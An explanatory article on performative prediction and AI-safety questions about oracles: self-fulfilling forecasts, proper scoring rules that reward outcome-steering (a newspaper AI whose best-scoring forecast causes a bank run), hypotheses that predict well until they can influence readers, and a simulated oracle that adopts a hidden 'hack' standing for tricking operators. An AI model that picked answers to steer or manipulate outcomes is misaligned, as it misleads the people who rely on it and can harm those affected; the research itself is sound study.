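# Whether systems that only predict can avoid influencing the world

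## Predicting, influencing and what "benign" means

A predictor is a system whose only output is a forecast, usually a probability distribution over outcomes. Weather models are predictors, and so is the part of a navigation app that estimates driving time. An oracle is a predictor that answers people's questions and takes no other action, such as placing orders or steering machines. But people act on its answers, and their actions sometimes change what they asked about. Researchers in AI safety want to know whether anyone can build a predictor that has such effects but never chooses its answers to produce them. As early as 1928, economists were debating the related question of whether a published forecast of social events can be right at all.

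### Forecasts that change their own outcome

In *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues give the example of a crowd driving home from a concert. An accident has partly blocked the main road, and the navigation app estimates that a small country road will be faster. The country road then jams because so many drivers take it, which makes the estimate wrong.

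As an invented example, suppose the app publishes a probability p that the country road will jam tonight. Drivers take the road if p is low and avoid it if p is high, so that the chance of a jam after the app publishes p is f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. This map f, from the announced forecast to the probability that holds after the announcement, is the reaction function. If the app announces 10%, the chance of a jam is 82%, and if it announces 90%, the chance is 18%. Only a forecast of 50% matches the chance of a jam after it is announced. A forecast with f(p) = p is called a fixed point, or a self-fulfilling forecast. A reaction function may have one fixed point, several or none.

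*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives two other simple forms for f(p), the probability of an event after the forecaster publishes a forecast p. Write q for the probability if the forecaster publishes nothing. Under "drift", the probability moves part of the way towards the forecast, so f(p) = αp + (1 − α)q, with α between 0 and 1. As long as α is below 1, the only fixed point is q, so the forecaster can publish q and be right. Under "reversion", confident forecasts push the probability towards 50%, as when a candidate's supporters hear that she is nearly certain to win and don't bother to vote. Here f(p) = 0.5w + (1 − w)q, where the weight w = 4(p − 0.5)² is largest for forecasts near 0 or 1. If a candidate would have a 90% chance without a forecast, publishing 90% lowers her chance to about 64%, and the forecaster would have to publish about 78% to be right.

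Anyone who trains or pays a forecaster also needs a way to grade it, and the usual instrument is a proper scoring rule: a score that is highest on average when the forecaster reports its true belief, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. The logarithmic rule pays ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. The quadratic rule, also known as the Brier score, pays −(1 − p)² if the event happens and −p² if it does not. If the event's real probability is q, the expected quadratic score works out as

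−(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The squared difference is zero when p = q and lowers the expected score otherwise, so an honest report does best. With q at 70%, reporting 70% scores −0.21 on average and reporting 90% scores −0.25. (Under the logarithmic rule the figures are −0.61 and −0.76.) The remainder, −q(1 − q), comes from uncertainty about the outcome, and the forecaster cannot change it while q is fixed. The proviso in the definition matters because once the forecast affects the outcome, q becomes f(p), and the whole expression depends on the published forecast.

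### Effects, rewards for effects, and choice

Three claims about a predictor can each be true or false independently of the others: that its forecasts have effects, that its score depends on those effects, and that it picks forecasts for their effects. It is easy to assume that the first implies the second and the second implies the third.

Predictions ordinarily have effects. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, describes an election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. If a respected analyst says nothing, Smith wins with a probability above 99.9%. If she announces on television that Jones will win, 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones, who then wins with a probability above 99.9%. Her announcement almost certainly changes the winner, but she need not prefer Jones or even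 know about the 18 people.

Grading gives a predictor an incentive to influence the world when answers that steer the outcome score better, or are more likely to survive selection, than answers that do not. For example, when a video platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the platform displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that such a model can reduce its error either by fitting people's existing behaviour more closely, which the paper calls learning, or by shifting their behaviour towards something easier to fit, which it calls steering. A score that counts only the error after deployment does not distinguish between the two.

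Whether a system chooses its answers for their effects is a separate question that depends on the system and the process that produced it. A system rewarded for steering may not be aiming to steer, just as a salesman on commission may never think about the commission. A predictor might also steer without being rewarded for it, because some part of it pursues its own goal.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) isolates the effects of prediction rather well. It adapts Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory in which a predictor guesses a person's choice and fills a box accordingly. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an "AI system" had predicted that the participant would take only B, and nothing if it had predicted both. The contents were fixed before the choice, so taking both always paid $1 more than taking B alone. In the last of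 the paper's four studies, 201 people recruited through Prolific played five rounds and learned the prediction and the result after each one. No algorithm made the predictions. The announced prediction was always "B alone" for 100 participants and "both" for the other 101.

Over the five rounds, the accuracy of these fixed predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The rise came from the group for which the system always predicted "both", where the share of people taking B alone fell to 30.6% by the final round. Behaviour in the other group barely changed. Participants' estimates of the system's accuracy stayed at about 58% on average.

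Naito and Shirado regard the pattern as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, but money may explain at least part of it. In the group that always got the prediction "both", Box B was empty every time, so anyone who took B alone earned nothing that round and had a reason to switch. Money cannot easily explain the whole pattern, since taking both boxes also paid a dollar more in the other group ($4 against $3) and people there did not drift towards it. But earning nothing is a stronger reason to switch than missing out on a dollar. Naito and Shirado did not include a group playing five rounds against a random device, because such a device conveys no steady expectation about anyone's behaviour. Without that comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the money attached to it.

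The one-shot studies give clearer evidence on this point because the payoffs were the same and only the description of the predictor differed. In a study of 200 people, 41% took B alone when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, against 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In a study of 601 people, the figures were 42% to 45% against about 15%. So the description changed behaviour before anyone had seen a result. In the repeated study, a predictor that always gave the same answer, and that nobody trained or rewarded, grew more accurate because people adjusted to it. Someone looking only at the accuracy figures could have thought the system itself was improving.

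### The debate over public prediction

The early debate was about the effects of forecasts and left incentives aside. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he held that any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome, and that this made social events different in kind from natural ones. Karl Popper named this the "Oedipus effect" in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), after the Greek king who fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it. Lowe (2018) notes in *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* that Popper considered whether the effect might endanger objective or precise prediction of social affairs.

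A mathematical reply already existed by then. Grunberg and Modigliani studied market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and in the same year Herbert Simon studied elections, where voters may flock to the expected winner or rally to the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which cause nothing because nobody else sees them. Both papers proved that if the outcome is bounded and the reaction function is continuous, at least one public prediction comes true after it is published. They used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but ordinary calculus is enough for a single probability p with reaction function f. Because f(p) is always between 0 and 1, f(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1. Since it is also continuous, it must equal zero for some p in that range, which means f(p) = p.

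A forecaster who knows f can solve for its fixed point before publishing anything, even when repeatedly correcting the forecast for the public's reaction would never reach it. *Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965) traces the original doubt about public prediction to the suspicion that each correction only provokes a new reaction, and so on forever. It also corrects the philosopher Roger Buck, who had taken Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem to mean that the successive corrections must converge. In the traffic example they do converge, slowly: 10% leads to 82%, then 24%, then 70%, closing in on 50%. If the drivers were a little more responsive, with f(p) = 1 − p, the corrections would alternate between 10% and 90% forever. The fixed point is 50% in both cases.

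Knowing f is hard, partly because it requires knowing how far the public will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, concludes that a correct public prediction may exist without any forecaster ever finding it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. The simple theorem no longer guarantees a correct prediction if behaviour jumps suddenly as the forecast changes. For example, if the chance of a jam is 90% for every forecast below 50% and 10% for every forecast of 50% or more, no announced forecast can be correct.

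Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gets around the jump by using a weaker standard of correctness. The forecaster may randomise, and it counts as correct if its errors average out to nearly zero on every test in a chosen collection. In the jump example, the app could toss a coin between 49.9% and 50.1%. The average forecast is then 50%, jams occur half the time, and the forecasts pass any test too coarse to tell the two apart. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can find such predictions efficiently without knowing the reaction function, by publishing forecasts and watching what follows. The proof uses algorithms that stay calibrated even when an adversary picks the outcomes, so they also work when the public merely reacts to forecasts.

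Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, still concludes that self-defeating reactions make prediction impossible in some cases. The disagreement seems smaller than it sounds, because Harel considers predictions that someone deduces from a theory and that people then believe, while Perdomo considers errors that cancel over many forecasts. Perdomo also acknowledges that the achievement can be weak, since a predictor can pass every test of this kind and explain none of the variation in outcomes.

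### Why question-answering looked safer

An AI system that acts picks its actions for their results, so its designers have to make sure it pursues the right ones. An oracle seemed to avoid that problem because it only has to be correct. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Rubi and Johannes suggest that an oracle could be powerful enough to change the world's course and still be easier to align with human intentions, since its domain is narrower. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) finds the same hope behind recent proposals such as Scientist AI, namely that a system that only reports its beliefs should not develop a drive to reshape the world.

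This reasoning fails when there are multiple fixed points. Rubi and Johannes imagine a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices rise. If it predicts a fall, people sell and prices fall (bank runs work similarly). Both forecasts would be correct, so accuracy cannot determine which one to give. To make the oracle give the forecast that is better for humanity, its designers would have to teach it what is better for humanity, which is the task they built an oracle to avoid.

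Rubi and Johannes would prefer what they call a "consequence-blind" oracle, which ignores the consequences of its prediction when choosing what to predict. They think such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default and know of no training method that makes it more likely. Heitzig accepts the influence, because people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by its answer, and tries instead to remove the oracle's choice of what to predict.

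The phrase "making induction benign" comes from Jessica Taylor's post *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, which was circulating by June 2017. An inductor is a general predictor that learns from a sequence of observations by weighing many hypotheses. In Taylor's example, people give an inductor data from a sensor and ask it to predict the next stretch, which will come from a person who spends a year thinking in a sealed room. A good inductor would give them the year's thinking at once. Taylor worried that some hypotheses inside the inductor could exploit the fact that people act on its predictions.

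A predictor is benign if neither it nor anything inside it selects outputs in order to cause harm. This is weaker than being harmless, because a benign predictor can still cause a traffic jam or a panic with a forecast that wasn't selected for that effect. A long record of accuracy doesn't prove that a predictor is benign, since a system with an ulterior purpose may have good reason to be accurate until an inaccurate answer would serve that purpose.

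Selection for effects can enter at four places. The scoring rule may give higher scores to answers that make the world easier to predict. The training procedure may pass that incentive on to the predictor if anything in training responds to what happens after people read the answers. One of the hypotheses that an inductor weighs may predict well only until it can influence whoever reads its predictions. A language model, which learns by predicting text, may imitate writers who chose their words to sway a reader.

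## What an accuracy score rewards when the forecast changes the outcome

When the chance of an event depends on the forecast, the expected quadratic score from the previous section becomes

−(p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term penalises error and the second penalises uncertainty, so the forecaster can now also improve its score by announcing a forecast that makes the outcome less uncertain.

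Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study a forecaster that knows f and always publishes the report with the highest expected score. They write S(p, q) for the expected score of a report p when the real probabilities are q, so this forecaster maximises S(p, f(p)). They call the maximising report performatively optimal. They call a report honest if it is a fixed point, f(p) = p, because the forecaster then still believes it after publishing it. Their main finding is that the performatively optimal report is generally not honest. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* had already shown that proper rules can reward manipulation, and it constructs a simple class of rules that avoids the problem, but only for particular forms of f and two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues allow any f and any number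 of outcomes.

### Why certainty pays

An honest forecaster's expected quadratic score is −0.25 when the event has a 50% chance, −0.09 when the chance is 90%, and zero when the event is certain. Its expected logarithmic scores in the same cases are −0.69, −0.33 and zero. A weather forecaster in a desert therefore outscores an equally skilled one on a stormy coast. This difference is harmless because neither forecaster can change the weather.

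Every strictly proper rule has some version of this feature. For any given report, the expected score is a straight-line function of the real probability q, because it is an average of two payoffs with weights q and 1 − q. Under a proper rule, the honest report gives the highest of all these lines at each q. The honest score, written G(q), therefore runs along the top of a family of straight lines, and a curve of that kind sags in the middle. Oesterheld and colleagues build on a theorem by the statisticians Gneiting and Raftery, which turns this picture into a formula. With one probability and a smooth rule it reads

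S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p),

which is the tangent to G at the reported p, read off at the real q. A sagging curve is highest at one of its ends, so some certain outcome always pays better than any uncertain one. The quadratic and logarithmic rules pay the same at both ends and least at 50%, while a lopsided rule may favour only one end.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) warns that a forecaster with influence could push the world towards being more predictable, and mentions as the worst case that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. *Performative Power* (2022) makes a milder version of the point about companies: a firm that both learns people's behaviour and steers it does at least as well as one that only learns it.

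How much the incentive to make outcomes more certain can change the world depends on f, which describes how the outcome responds to the forecast. The score rewards certainty only about the question asked, and the forecaster can bring about only outcomes that some announcement would cause. An app that predicts tonight's traffic probably couldn't do much worse than jam a road, whatever it announced. A widely trusted system that answers broad questions about the economy can bring about a wider range of outcomes.

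### The bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. After the newspaper announces p, the chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so those are the fixed points. The paper scales the quadratic score so that a certain and correct forecast earns 1. (Its score is 1 plus twice the expression at the start of this section, which leaves every ranking unchanged.) The paper does not print the scores for this example, but they are easy to compute:

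| Announced chance of a run | Real chance after the announcement | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

For the last row, f(1) = 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946, so a forecast of 100% scores 2 × 0.946 − 1 = 0.892, and no other forecast scores higher. The 3% in the first row is roughly the forecaster's best option at the calm end.

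The best-scoring report, 100%, overstates the chance of a run by 5.4 percentage points, so it would slightly mislead a reader who took it literally. It still scores best because announcing it makes the outcome more certain, which improves the score by more than the error worsens it.

More seriously, the same report nearly guarantees a bank run, when an honest forecast of 10% was available. The score gives no credit for bank runs as such. The report that causes panic scores best because, in this example, the newspaper can make depositors slightly more certain to run than to stay calm. A high forecast leaves a 5.4% chance that they don't run, while a low one leaves about an 8% chance that they do. If f were a little different, the same forecaster would have calmed everyone down. The logarithmic rule also favors a report that causes panic, but a less extreme one. Its best report is about 97%,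 which leads to a real chance of about 94%.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's distinction between learning and steering applies here. Suppose the newspaper has been publishing 10%, so that the current chance of a run is 10%. If that chance stayed the same, an announcement of 100% would score −0.8, which is very poor. The depositors' reaction to the announcement adds 1.692, so the forecaster's success comes entirely from steering.

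Requiring honesty would not fully solve the problem. If the forecaster had to choose among the three fixed points, the quadratic rule would leave it indifferent between 10% and 90%, and it would never choose 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, a fixed point between other fixed points never scores best.

### How far the best report strays

With two outcomes, a short calculation gives the size of the error. Put f(p) in place of q in the tangent formula, and look for the p at which the score stops rising. If the best report is strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

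p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p).

The left side is the error. On the right, f′(p) measures the forecast's influence, or how much the real probability changes when the announced one changes slightly. The ratio G′/G″ comes from the scoring rule and compares how steeply the rule rewards certainty with how sharply it penalizes small misreports.

For the quadratic rule, the ratio is p − ½. Suppose an event would have a 70% chance without any forecast, and the real chance moves part of the way towards the forecast, as in the "drift" function from the previous section. If it moves a fifth of the way, the report with the highest expected score is about 77%, which makes the real chance about 71%. The expected score rises only from 0.580 to 0.585, but a system that maximises its score will still report about 77%. If the chance moves half of the way, the best report is 100%, while the real chance is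 85%.

The formula also shows why the best report is almost never a fixed point. The error is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point, or if the report is exactly where G is lowest, which is 50% for the usual rules. The traffic app in the previous section is one such coincidence, since its only fixed point is 50%, and the honest report is best under the quadratic rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such coincidences have probability zero when f is drawn from a sufficiently smooth random distribution, for any number of outcomes and any sufficiently smooth, strictly proper rule.

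The theorem covers only reports that give every outcome a probability above zero. It therefore leaves out the most dangerous kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, which is announced with complete confidence and makes its outcome certain. If announcing a bank run with 100% confidence made the run certain, the announcement would be honest and would earn a perfect score.

The paper proves that, for any number of outcomes, the error is at most the strength of influence times a property of the scoring rule, a bound of the same form as the formula. Let L be the most that the real probabilities can move per unit of change in the forecast. With two outcomes, the quadratic rule keeps the error below L/2, and the logarithmic rule keeps it below about 0.22L. If a 10-point change in the forecast never moves the real chance by more than 2 points, then L is 0.2, and the error is at most 10 percentage points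 under the quadratic rule and about 4.5 under the logarithmic one. This favours the logarithmic rule, which developers also use to train language models. However, its errors near 0% and 100% remain large when measured in odds, which may be the measure people care about for rare disasters.

A forecast with a small error can still have a large effect on the world. In one of the paper's examples, f(p) equals 0.8 − 0.97(0.8 − p) for forecasts below 80% and stays at 80% for higher ones. The only fixed point is 80%. But if the forecaster announces 0%, the real chance falls to 2.4%, so the forecast is off by only 2.4 points even though it has lowered the chance by almost 78. Under the quadratic rule it scores 0.952, against 0.68 for the honest 80%. The paper proves that as L approaches 1, the best report can be almost the full range away from the only fixed point under any proper rule.

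A common intuition is that self-fulfilling prophecies are less of a worry when there is only one fixed point. A reply under *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the forum post that preceded the paper, suggests this. It seems right for a forecaster that reports fixed points, but one that maximises its score may report something other than the single fixed point.

Spreading influence over many forecasters should help, because the bound on error is proportional to influence. Oesterheld and colleagues model a prediction market in which the public forecast is a weighted average of individual reports and a proper rule scores each participant. In equilibrium, the bound on each participant's error shrinks with that participant's weight, so the bound for someone with 1% of the weight is about a hundredth of the bound for a sole forecaster. If one participant has a very large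 weight, the market's forecast can still be wrong even when the small participants are accurate. The result also assumes that participants choose separately. A hundred copies of the same AI system that reasoned about their joint effect might behave more like a single large participant.

### Whether a better scoring rule would help

A designer might hope to choose a rule for which G′/G″ is always small. With two outcomes this is possible. If G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, the ratio is 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most L/K, and a large enough K makes it as small as the designer likes. With L = 0.5, a K of 50 keeps the error within one percentage point. (The constant printed in the paper's proof is half of what its own bound requires, but this doesn't affect the theorem.)

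But this rule makes the stakes extremely uneven. The penalty for a small misreport grows in proportion to e^(Kp). With K = 50, the penalty for the same small misreport is about 72 billion times as large when the real chance is 75% as when it is 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one range and a few cents in another. An AI system trained on such a score might learn to predict well only where the stakes are high. They also prove that any proper rule that guarantees a small error for two outcomes has stakes that vary exponentially, even between probabilities of 25% and 75%.

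The exponential rule also favours some fixed points over others. In the form given here it favours the highest one, which for the newspaper means a bank run. A designer could reverse the rule so that low probabilities score higher. With K = 50, the newspaper's best report would then be about 8.9%, with a real chance of about 9.6%. That is a good result, but the designer had to know that a bank run is bad and build this into the rule. Rubi and Johannes, two of the paper's four authors, had objected to oracles because someone must still decide which self-fulfilling answer is better, and that objection applies here too.

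With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Suppose candidate A's chance of winning an election is 60% plus a tenth of the gap between the forecasts for B and C, perhaps because talk of a clear runner-up makes A's supporters turn out. B and C split the rest equally. Under the quadratic scoring rule, the report with the highest expected score gives A about 61%, B 24% and C 15%, although B and C each really have just under 20%. The forecaster gains by misreporting B's and C's chances because doing so makes A's victory slightly more certain.

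Another scoring rule might prevent this particular lie, but every rule allows some lie of the same kind. With two outcomes, the forecaster can only misreport upwards or downwards, and the exponential rule penalizes both heavily relative to the gain. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts fill a triangle, and the forecaster can also misreport sideways, along a line on which the honest score G stays level. Penalizing sideways lies heavily everywhere would require these level lines to bend sharply everywhere, but one of them has to pass around a fairly large circle in the middle of the triangle, so part of it must bend gently. The proof uses a gently bending stretch to construct an f for which a sideways lie raises the forecaster's score.

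The theorem rules out arbitrary precision but leaves open whether some rule could be much better than the quadratic one. When influence is weak, the proof shows that the unavoidable error is at least about 0.013L, while the quadratic rule's error for three outcomes is at most about 0.82L. Both figures are straight-line distances between probability distributions.

### The simulations

Oesterheld and colleagues computed best reports under the quadratic rule for many reaction functions to see how large the errors might typically be. With two outcomes, they used straight-line functions of the same form as the drift function, f(p) = p* + α(p − p*), where p* is the fixed point and α runs from 0 to 1. For α up to 0.5, the worst errors were as large as the theoretical bound allows. For higher α, they shrank, because f(p) gets close to p and a report cannot exceed 100%. Some errors were fairly large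 even when α was small.

With five outcomes, the researchers used functions of the form f(p) = Ap, where A is a random matrix. Each column of A, drawn uniformly from all possible distributions, is the distribution that would hold if the forecaster announced one of the outcomes as certain. They generated 1,000 functions and stopped 52 runs that had not finished within two minutes. Across the remaining 948, the median inaccuracy, measured as the distance between p and f(p), was 0.076. The mean was 0.100, which is the distance that results from moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. The mean distance from the best report to the fixed point was 0.152, or about 11 points.

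The inaccuracy correlated more with the position of the fixed point (0.41) than with the strength of influence (0.31). This fits the two-outcome formula, in which the pull grows as the report moves away from 50%. The bound based on L alone was a poor estimate, exceeding the actual error by 0.404 on average. A version that also uses the report came within 0.064, but nobody can calculate it before seeing the report.

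These averages describe random matrices and aren't estimates for real forecasts. The trend lines imply that the average influence was about 0.56, meaning a change in the forecast could move the real probabilities by more than half as much. A poll or a traffic estimate may sometimes have that much influence, but most forecasts surely have far less. The 52 unfinished runs may also have been unusual cases. The simulations do show that sizeable errors can occur without a carefully built counterexample.

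### Scoring only the error

The results so far concern rules that score one forecast against one outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) instead separates the score into the two parts described at the start of this section and proposes grading the forecaster on the error alone. In the bank-run example, the penalty would be (p − f(p))². It would be about 0.003 for an announcement of 100% and zero at all three fixed points, so the forecaster would no longer have an incentive to favour predictable outcomes.

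The difficulty is that whoever grades the forecast does not know f(p) and has to estimate it. Boeken and colleagues show that this is possible if the grader sees at least two independent outcomes that follow the same forecast. Let m be the share of n outcomes in which the event happened. For a forecast p, the penalty is

(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

Suppose the forecast is 90%, the real chance is also 90%, and the grader sees two outcomes. The penalty is 0.01 if the event happens both times, −0.09 if it happens once, and 0.81 if it never happens. These penalties average to exactly zero when weighted by their probabilities (81%, 18% and 1%). A forecast of 100% when the real chance is 94.6% would rightly have a positive average penalty, 0.003. The estimate can be very noisy without changing the incentive, because only the average matters to a forecaster that maximises its expected score.

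This is a real advance, and it avoids the exponential stakes, but it needs repeated outcomes. A lender that publishes one default rate for thousands of similar borrowers can use it, but a newspaper that predicts a run on one bank sees only one outcome, which makes the formula divide by zero. The method also doesn't determine which prediction to publish when there are several fixed points. If 10% and 90% are both fixed points, both have a penalty of zero, so something other than the score determines whether the bank is likely to fail.

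Boeken and colleagues also prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can still reward false reports when the forecaster predicts what would happen under each possible response to the forecast. To address this, Hudson proposes scoring two or more forecasters against each other.

### The assumption of a score-maximiser

All of these results describe a forecaster that knows how the public will react and picks its report to maximise S(p, f(p)). Oesterheld and colleagues have in mind a highly capable expert, human or artificial. They treat honest prediction as good and every other incentive as a problem, which they acknowledge is a simplistic view of safety. Their model contains one forecast on one question, so it does not cover a system that spends effort on becoming more influential or uses its current answer to make later questions easier.

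Knowing f well enough to exploit it is hard. Kehrenberg and colleagues note in their survey that finding the performatively optimal model is usually much harder than finding a performatively stable one, which only has to be the best fit to the outcomes it produces itself. Stability can be confirmed by examining one model alone, but confirming that a model is optimal requires comparing it with how every other model would do if it were deployed instead. They still consider the optimal model typically the more desirable target, because its error is lowest. Developers who follow ordinary practice might therefore aim for what Oesterheld and colleagues regard as dishonest.

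Still, a scoring rule that would reward manipulation does not by itself produce a model that manipulates. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on historical data in which none of its own predictions ever affected an outcome. An oracle that ignores its influence and one that exploits it could fit such data equally well, so the training score would not show which one had been produced. Hudson lists ways an oracle that exploits its influence might arise anyway. A model might search over possible predictions for the one with the highest expected score, or it might generalise to exploiting its influence once it is deployed and has learned that people read its answers. Competition between models could favour those whose predictions happen to make the world easier to predict, even if no individual model is optimising for that. Developers might also build powerful models without gradient-based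 training, the usual method, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its error.

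## Which training procedures pass that incentive on to the predictor

The forecaster in the previous section knew how people would react and picked whichever report scored best. Training adjusts a model little by little in response to a signal, without giving it that knowledge or aim. A model therefore learns to steer outcomes only if the signal rewards steering, or if the model generalises in a way its developers never trained.

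For the quadratic score in its original, unscaled form, a short calculation separates the two kinds of reward. If the forecast p rises slightly, the expected score changes at the rate

2(f(p) − p) + (2p − 1)f′(p).

(The scaled score in the bank-run example changes at twice this rate.) The first term, which we can call learning, pulls the forecast towards the current chance of the event and is zero at a fixed point. The second term, which we can call steering, comes from the forecast's effect on the outcome. Where a higher forecast makes the event more likely, steering pushes the forecast away from 50%, because a more lopsided outcome is easier to predict. A training procedure passes on the incentive to influence if the steering term reaches the model, or if something else in the procedure has the same effect.

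### One pass over past data

Developers first train most predictors on data recorded before the model existed. The model makes a forecast, the training program looks up what happened, and gradient descent moves the forecast towards it. No output can change the record, so the steering term is zero for every entry and training doesn't reward outputs for their effects. This requires no extra work from developers as long as nobody acts on the model's outputs and feeds the results back into training.

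A model without this incentive can still do harm. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites a medical model that rated asthma patients as being at low risk from pneumonia. Their risk was low because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that trusted the prediction and relaxed their treatment would endanger them, even though nothing in training rewarded the model for that effect.

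A model can also learn from past data how forecasts affect what people do. Records of polls, credit ratings and stock tips include what people did after reading them. A model that predicts such records well may learn a good deal about f without ever being rewarded for using it.

### Retraining on outcomes the last model helped cause

Developers usually retrain a deployed model as new outcomes come in, and by then the old model has influenced those outcomes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this situation its standard mathematical form. (Two of the four authors, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, also wrote the 2023 review discussed above.) Write θ for the model's adjustable numbers, ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on a data point z, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying it. A model θ* is performatively stable if

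θ* minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over θ, with z drawn from D(θ*).

A stable model θ* has the lowest loss when all candidates are evaluated on D(θ*), the data that θ* causes, so retraining on those data would return the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate is evaluated on the data it would itself cause. For a single probability under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

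The bank-run example shows how retraining arrives at a fixed point, a forecast that matches the rate of runs it produces. Suppose a publisher owns newspapers in thousands of similar towns, announces the same chance of a run in all of them, and measures how often runs follow. If f(p) is the measured rate after a forecast of p, retraining sets the next forecast to f(p).

| First forecast | After 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 |
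|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.6% | 44.6% | 31.7% | 11.6% |
| 70% | 71.8% | 73.8% | 80.3% | 88.0% |

The upper row is moving toward the fixed point at 10% and the lower row toward the one at 90%. The fixed point at 60% separates them, because a forecast slightly above or below 60% moves further away from it. The procedure never compares a world with few bank runs to a world with many, and it does not favor either. It also never settles on 100%, the best-scoring report, because if the publisher announced 100%, runs would follow in 94.6% of towns and the next forecast would be lower.

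This procedure also gives an output no credit for its effect, although the effect decides what the next model learns. That is safer than steering, but the outcome depends on the starting point, and depositors may still lose their savings even though no part of the system selected for that result.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues use two types of coin, X = 1 and X = −1, to show how stable and optimal predictions differ. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the real chance is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, then 0.25, then 0.2625, approaching the stable value μ/(1 − ε), about 0.267. At that value, the model correctly predicts a 76.7% chance of heads for the first type of coin. The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4, where the model predicts 90% for the same type when the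 real chance is 80%, but has a lower average loss (0.170 against 0.179).

The paper proves that retraining converges to a unique stable model if the loss curves sharply enough, changes smoothly enough, and the data do not respond too strongly to the model. For one forecast scored by the quadratic rule, retraining converges if the slope of f stays below 1 in absolute value. The newspaper example breaks this condition, because f has a slope of 1.225 at the middle fixed point. Where the conditions hold, the stable and optimal models are also close together. Kehrenberg and colleagues warn that the two can be far apart even when the data react to the model in simple ways, and that retraining is then provably worse than the optimum. They treat this as a shortcoming, but it is partly an advantage for anyone worried about manipulation, because the model could have gained some of the lost accuracy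 only by steering.

A stable forecast need not be usefully accurate. The researcher Stuart Armstrong simulated an oracle that ignores its own effect on the outcome. It forecasts a number between −5 and 5, receives an outcome that depends on that forecast, and next forecasts the average of all outcomes so far. Armstrong ran the simulation 1,000 times, for 10,000 steps each. In 69.3% of runs the oracle settled at 4, a fixed point where the outcome is so noisy that the average squared error is 16. In the other 30.7% it stayed at the lower limit of −5, where the expected outcome was −8, outside the permitted range, and the squared error was 9. A forecast of −2.5 would have had a squared error of only 0.25. In both groups the oracle was more accurate in the early steps than after it had settled.

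Armstrong also tried oracles that tested every permitted answer during the first 1,000 steps and then repeated the one with the lowest average error. An oracle limited to the 11 whole numbers chose −2 or −3, about equally often, with an error of about 1. An oracle with 101 possible answers found 2.5, where Armstrong had hidden a "hack" that stood for tricking the operators or tampering with the setup. That answer had zero error, and the oracle repeated it for the remaining 9,000 steps. Comparing answers by their results made the oracle more accurate than ignoring their effects did, but it also led the oracle to use the hack when that answer was available.

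Medicine has less artificial examples of retraining going wrong. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites evidence that naive updating can make even an accurate model worse when its predictions change the outcomes. It also cites a finding that a model's false-positive rate rises if people rely too heavily on the model and it later trains on cases it made predictions about.

### Gradients that run through the reaction

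Ordinary gradient descent treats the recorded outcome as a constant. To include the steering term, a developer has to replace that constant with a formula for how the world reacts and differentiate through it. The gradient then fully includes the output's effect on the outcome. In the newspaper example, retraining stops at 90%, but a gradient that includes the depositors' reaction moves the forecast from there to 100%. From the 10% fixed point, it moves the forecast down to about 3%.

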